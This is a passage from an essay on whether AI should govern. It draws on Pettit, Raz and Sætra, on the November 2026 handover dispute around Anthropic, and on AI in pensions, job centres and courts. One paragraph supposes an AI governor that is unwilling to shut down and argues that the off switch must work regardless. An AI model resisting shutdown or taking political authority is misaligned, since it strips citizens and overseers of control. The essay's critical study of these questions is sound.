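Some people who work on AI hope for something close to a kindly master. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes "handoverism", the idea that humanity should survive but let AI direct its future. One of Teslo's examples is the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit, provided people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned with their interests. Teslo doubts that people could ever establish this, and cannot see what role democracy or most people's consent would have.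 Pettit's objection would hold even if they could establish it, because people would still depend on the AI's goodwill.

Governments also have the power to interfere with people, so Pettit has to explain how anyone can be free under one. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he answers that citizens must share equally in controlling the government. Their control must not depend on the government's willingness to go along with it. It must also be effective enough that someone who loses out can see a decision as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile will.

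A real power to remove an AI governor goes further towards meeting Pettit's objection than the other two, because control is what he wants. But if the governor shuts down only because its training makes it willing to, citizens depend on its willingness much as a slave depends on his master's mood. Engineers would have to make the off switch work even when the governor is unwilling to shut down. If the developer can retrain the governor without permission, citizens depend on the developer's will in the same way. And parliament's power to remove the governor does little for the widow, who is one voter among millions, unless she can also appeal the refusal in her own case.

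Pettit's argument applies to human rulers as well as AI ones. A prisoner is dominated if a human warden can withhold medicine on a whim. The prisoner might be freer under an AI warden if a judge could block any of its orders before they took effect. People who fear domination could therefore prefer a tightly controlled AI to a loosely controlled official, while rejecting any AI that nobody could remove.

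### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz defends a kind of authority that does not depend on a vote. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that a person normally has authority over others if obeying that person would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgement would. For example, farmers who share a river already have reason to leave enough water for people downstream, but none of them can calculate a fair share. On this argument, a river authority's orders bind the farmers if obeying would bring them closer to a fair share than guessing would, and the authority need not be human.

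Raz's theory still gives an AI much less than a general right to rule. Its authority would vary from person to person, depending on what each knew. Raz suggests that a government may have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on the safety of drugs, or over a lifelong villager on the care of the local river. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he adds that obedience is justified only where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself. An AI that was better than people at choosing spouses would not gain authority over marriage, and a nation might reasonably want to choose its basic goals for itself too.

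In the same article, Raz argues that people need to be able to form reliable beliefs about who has authority over them. A strict standard therefore helps to justify an AI's authority, since the farmers could learn through trials and audits that the system's orders were better than their own guesses. Raz also distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones. The answer to a long sum may be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing, but if exactly one of the figures added was a fraction, a whole-number answer is clearly wrong, even if the error is small. A legislature could likewise cancel clearly mistaken orders without repeating all the system's reasoning.

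The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz objects that Raz neglects how rulers get their power, which matters greatly in a democracy. If two equally good river systems issued incompatible orders, their skill could not settle which one the farmers should obey. Raz holds that only a body people actually follow can have political authority. That would favour whichever system was already in use, which is an unattractive result if a company had installed it without asking anyone. Raz's theory also fits the widow's case badly, because she wants the money she is owed, and a refusal does not help her act on any reason of her own.

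Sætra defends AI in politics more directly. He argues that politics should first settle a society's basic values and then carry out the policies that serve them best, which AI may become better than people at finding. He considers five objections:

- People may need political activity in order to thrive.
- A government may need their participation to be legitimate.
- Machines are not moral beings, so perhaps they should not decide matters that affect people's lives.
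- Citizens could not see how the machines reached their decisions.
- It would be unclear who was accountable for them.

Sætra concludes that none of these objections is decisive if people control the society's direction and fundamental goals, and if the system has mechanisms for control and backup. He calls his defence "shallow" and assumes that AI can make better policy, which was hypothetical when he wrote.

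Sætra's conditions are close to a strict standard with a real power of removal, and they would satisfy Estlund and Pettit better than Rawls. But goals are hard to separate from the means of reaching them. Suppose parliament gives an AI €100 million to reduce poverty among widows. The AI could pay €10,000 each to the 10,000 poorest, or €5,000 each to 20,000. Both options fit the goal, and choosing between them is as political as choosing the goal. Sætra accepts that technical questions are political too, so parliament would have to approve the important tradeoffs as well as the aims.

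### The dispute of November 2026

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November 2026), Madison Mills, citing unnamed sources, described a common view inside Anthropic that people should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees agree that humanity will safely hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

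Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, Amodei told the New York Times that when lives or safety depend on a decision, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he suggested that in one possible future economy, AI systems might distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values. But he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

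Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more autonomy for such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases", though he thinks society may need to slow or stop some uses. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Amanda Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He said that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

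Two of Amodei's rivals had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for all human agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch". Altman has also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the same phrase Amodei used. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

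Amodei's denial and the original article can both be true, since he was describing his own view and the sources were describing the views of some of his staff. The Straits Times notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Expecting a handover is also different from wanting one, though the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI executive Dean Ball says the industry has a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he explains that people share this view because they think such control is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

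Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such powerful AI at all. He quotes Amodei as suggesting in February that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, but not yet, because legislation is so slow. This objection is close to Estlund's complaint, since a company that consults the public only after deciding to build the AI is still the boss.

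### Tasks that are also acts of government

Amodei's distinction works well for his examples, in which a passenger tells the car where to go, a regulator decides whether to approve the drug, and a customer can reject the software. It works less well for public administration. A system that applies the pension rules to the widow's file and refuses her claim has completed a task, but its refusal also has the force of law. Mills reports that Amodei has said fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deploy them first. Such a weapon would also be completing a task while using the most coercive power a state has.

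These cases depend on how much the law leaves the system to decide. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' pension program follows fixed rules, so people had done most of the governing before it processed any files. Suppose instead that a statute lets the agency accept late claims for "good cause", and that an AI system decides 10,000 of them. It accepts claims from people who were in hospital and rejects claims from people who were too grief-stricken to fill in the form. That distinction becomes the country's policy on late claims, although nobody voted for it. Clerks also make policy this way, but they tend to disagree with one another, which makes it more likely that someone will notice and take the question to court.

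A legislature could keep the system's work closer to a mere task by requiring it to stop whenever the published rules do not settle a case. An official would then decide, for example, whether grief counts as good cause and publish the answer, and the system would apply it to everyone. This would delay the first few cases but very few later ones.

Calling the system an assistant would not answer the objection. Until 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. Staff were supposed to review its recommendations, but *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* reports that they questioned fewer than 1 percent. The recommendations may have been good, but the program was still making nearly all the decisions, while the law treated them as the work of officials.

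### Making AI rule look acceptable

A strict standard might make people too willing to accept AI government. An agency whose system had passed a demanding trial could show the certificate to anyone who objected, even though a certificate of accuracy doesn't establish who should decide. Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become rituals that comfort people but reveal little about how an organisation performs. Albania's government won publicity for Diella without any such trial, and a certificate would have made it more persuasive.

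Certificates could also make it easier to extend AI rule one step at a time. A system that had been certified to handle simple pensions would look like the natural choice for disability claims, then for housing. Sætra calls this "AI creep" and warns that it could produce a government by AI that nobody had designed or voted for.

The usual reply is that people are already handing decisions to AI, so the practical choice is whether to do it with or without rules. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, considers the Axios article uncharitable for this reason. He writes that AI will of course hold some decision-making power, and points to the coding agent he was running at the time, but he does not recommend AI government. He thinks AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent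 AI.

This reply is persuasive for systems that already decide claims. The Department of Veterans Affairs has used a computer program to grant pensions since 2020. Refusing to write rules for the program would leave it running, with poorer records and slower corrections for claimants. Strict rules can even help opponents of AI government, because a public register shows how much power officials have already handed over.

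The reply is much weaker for powers that no AI yet holds. If a legislature published a standard for AI judges, companies would start building systems to meet it, and debate would soon be about what score a system needs to pass. Legislators who doubt that a machine should ever send someone to prison should vote on that question before anyone designs the test. After an agency has spent years proving that its AI judge works, few of them will want to object that the public never asked for one.
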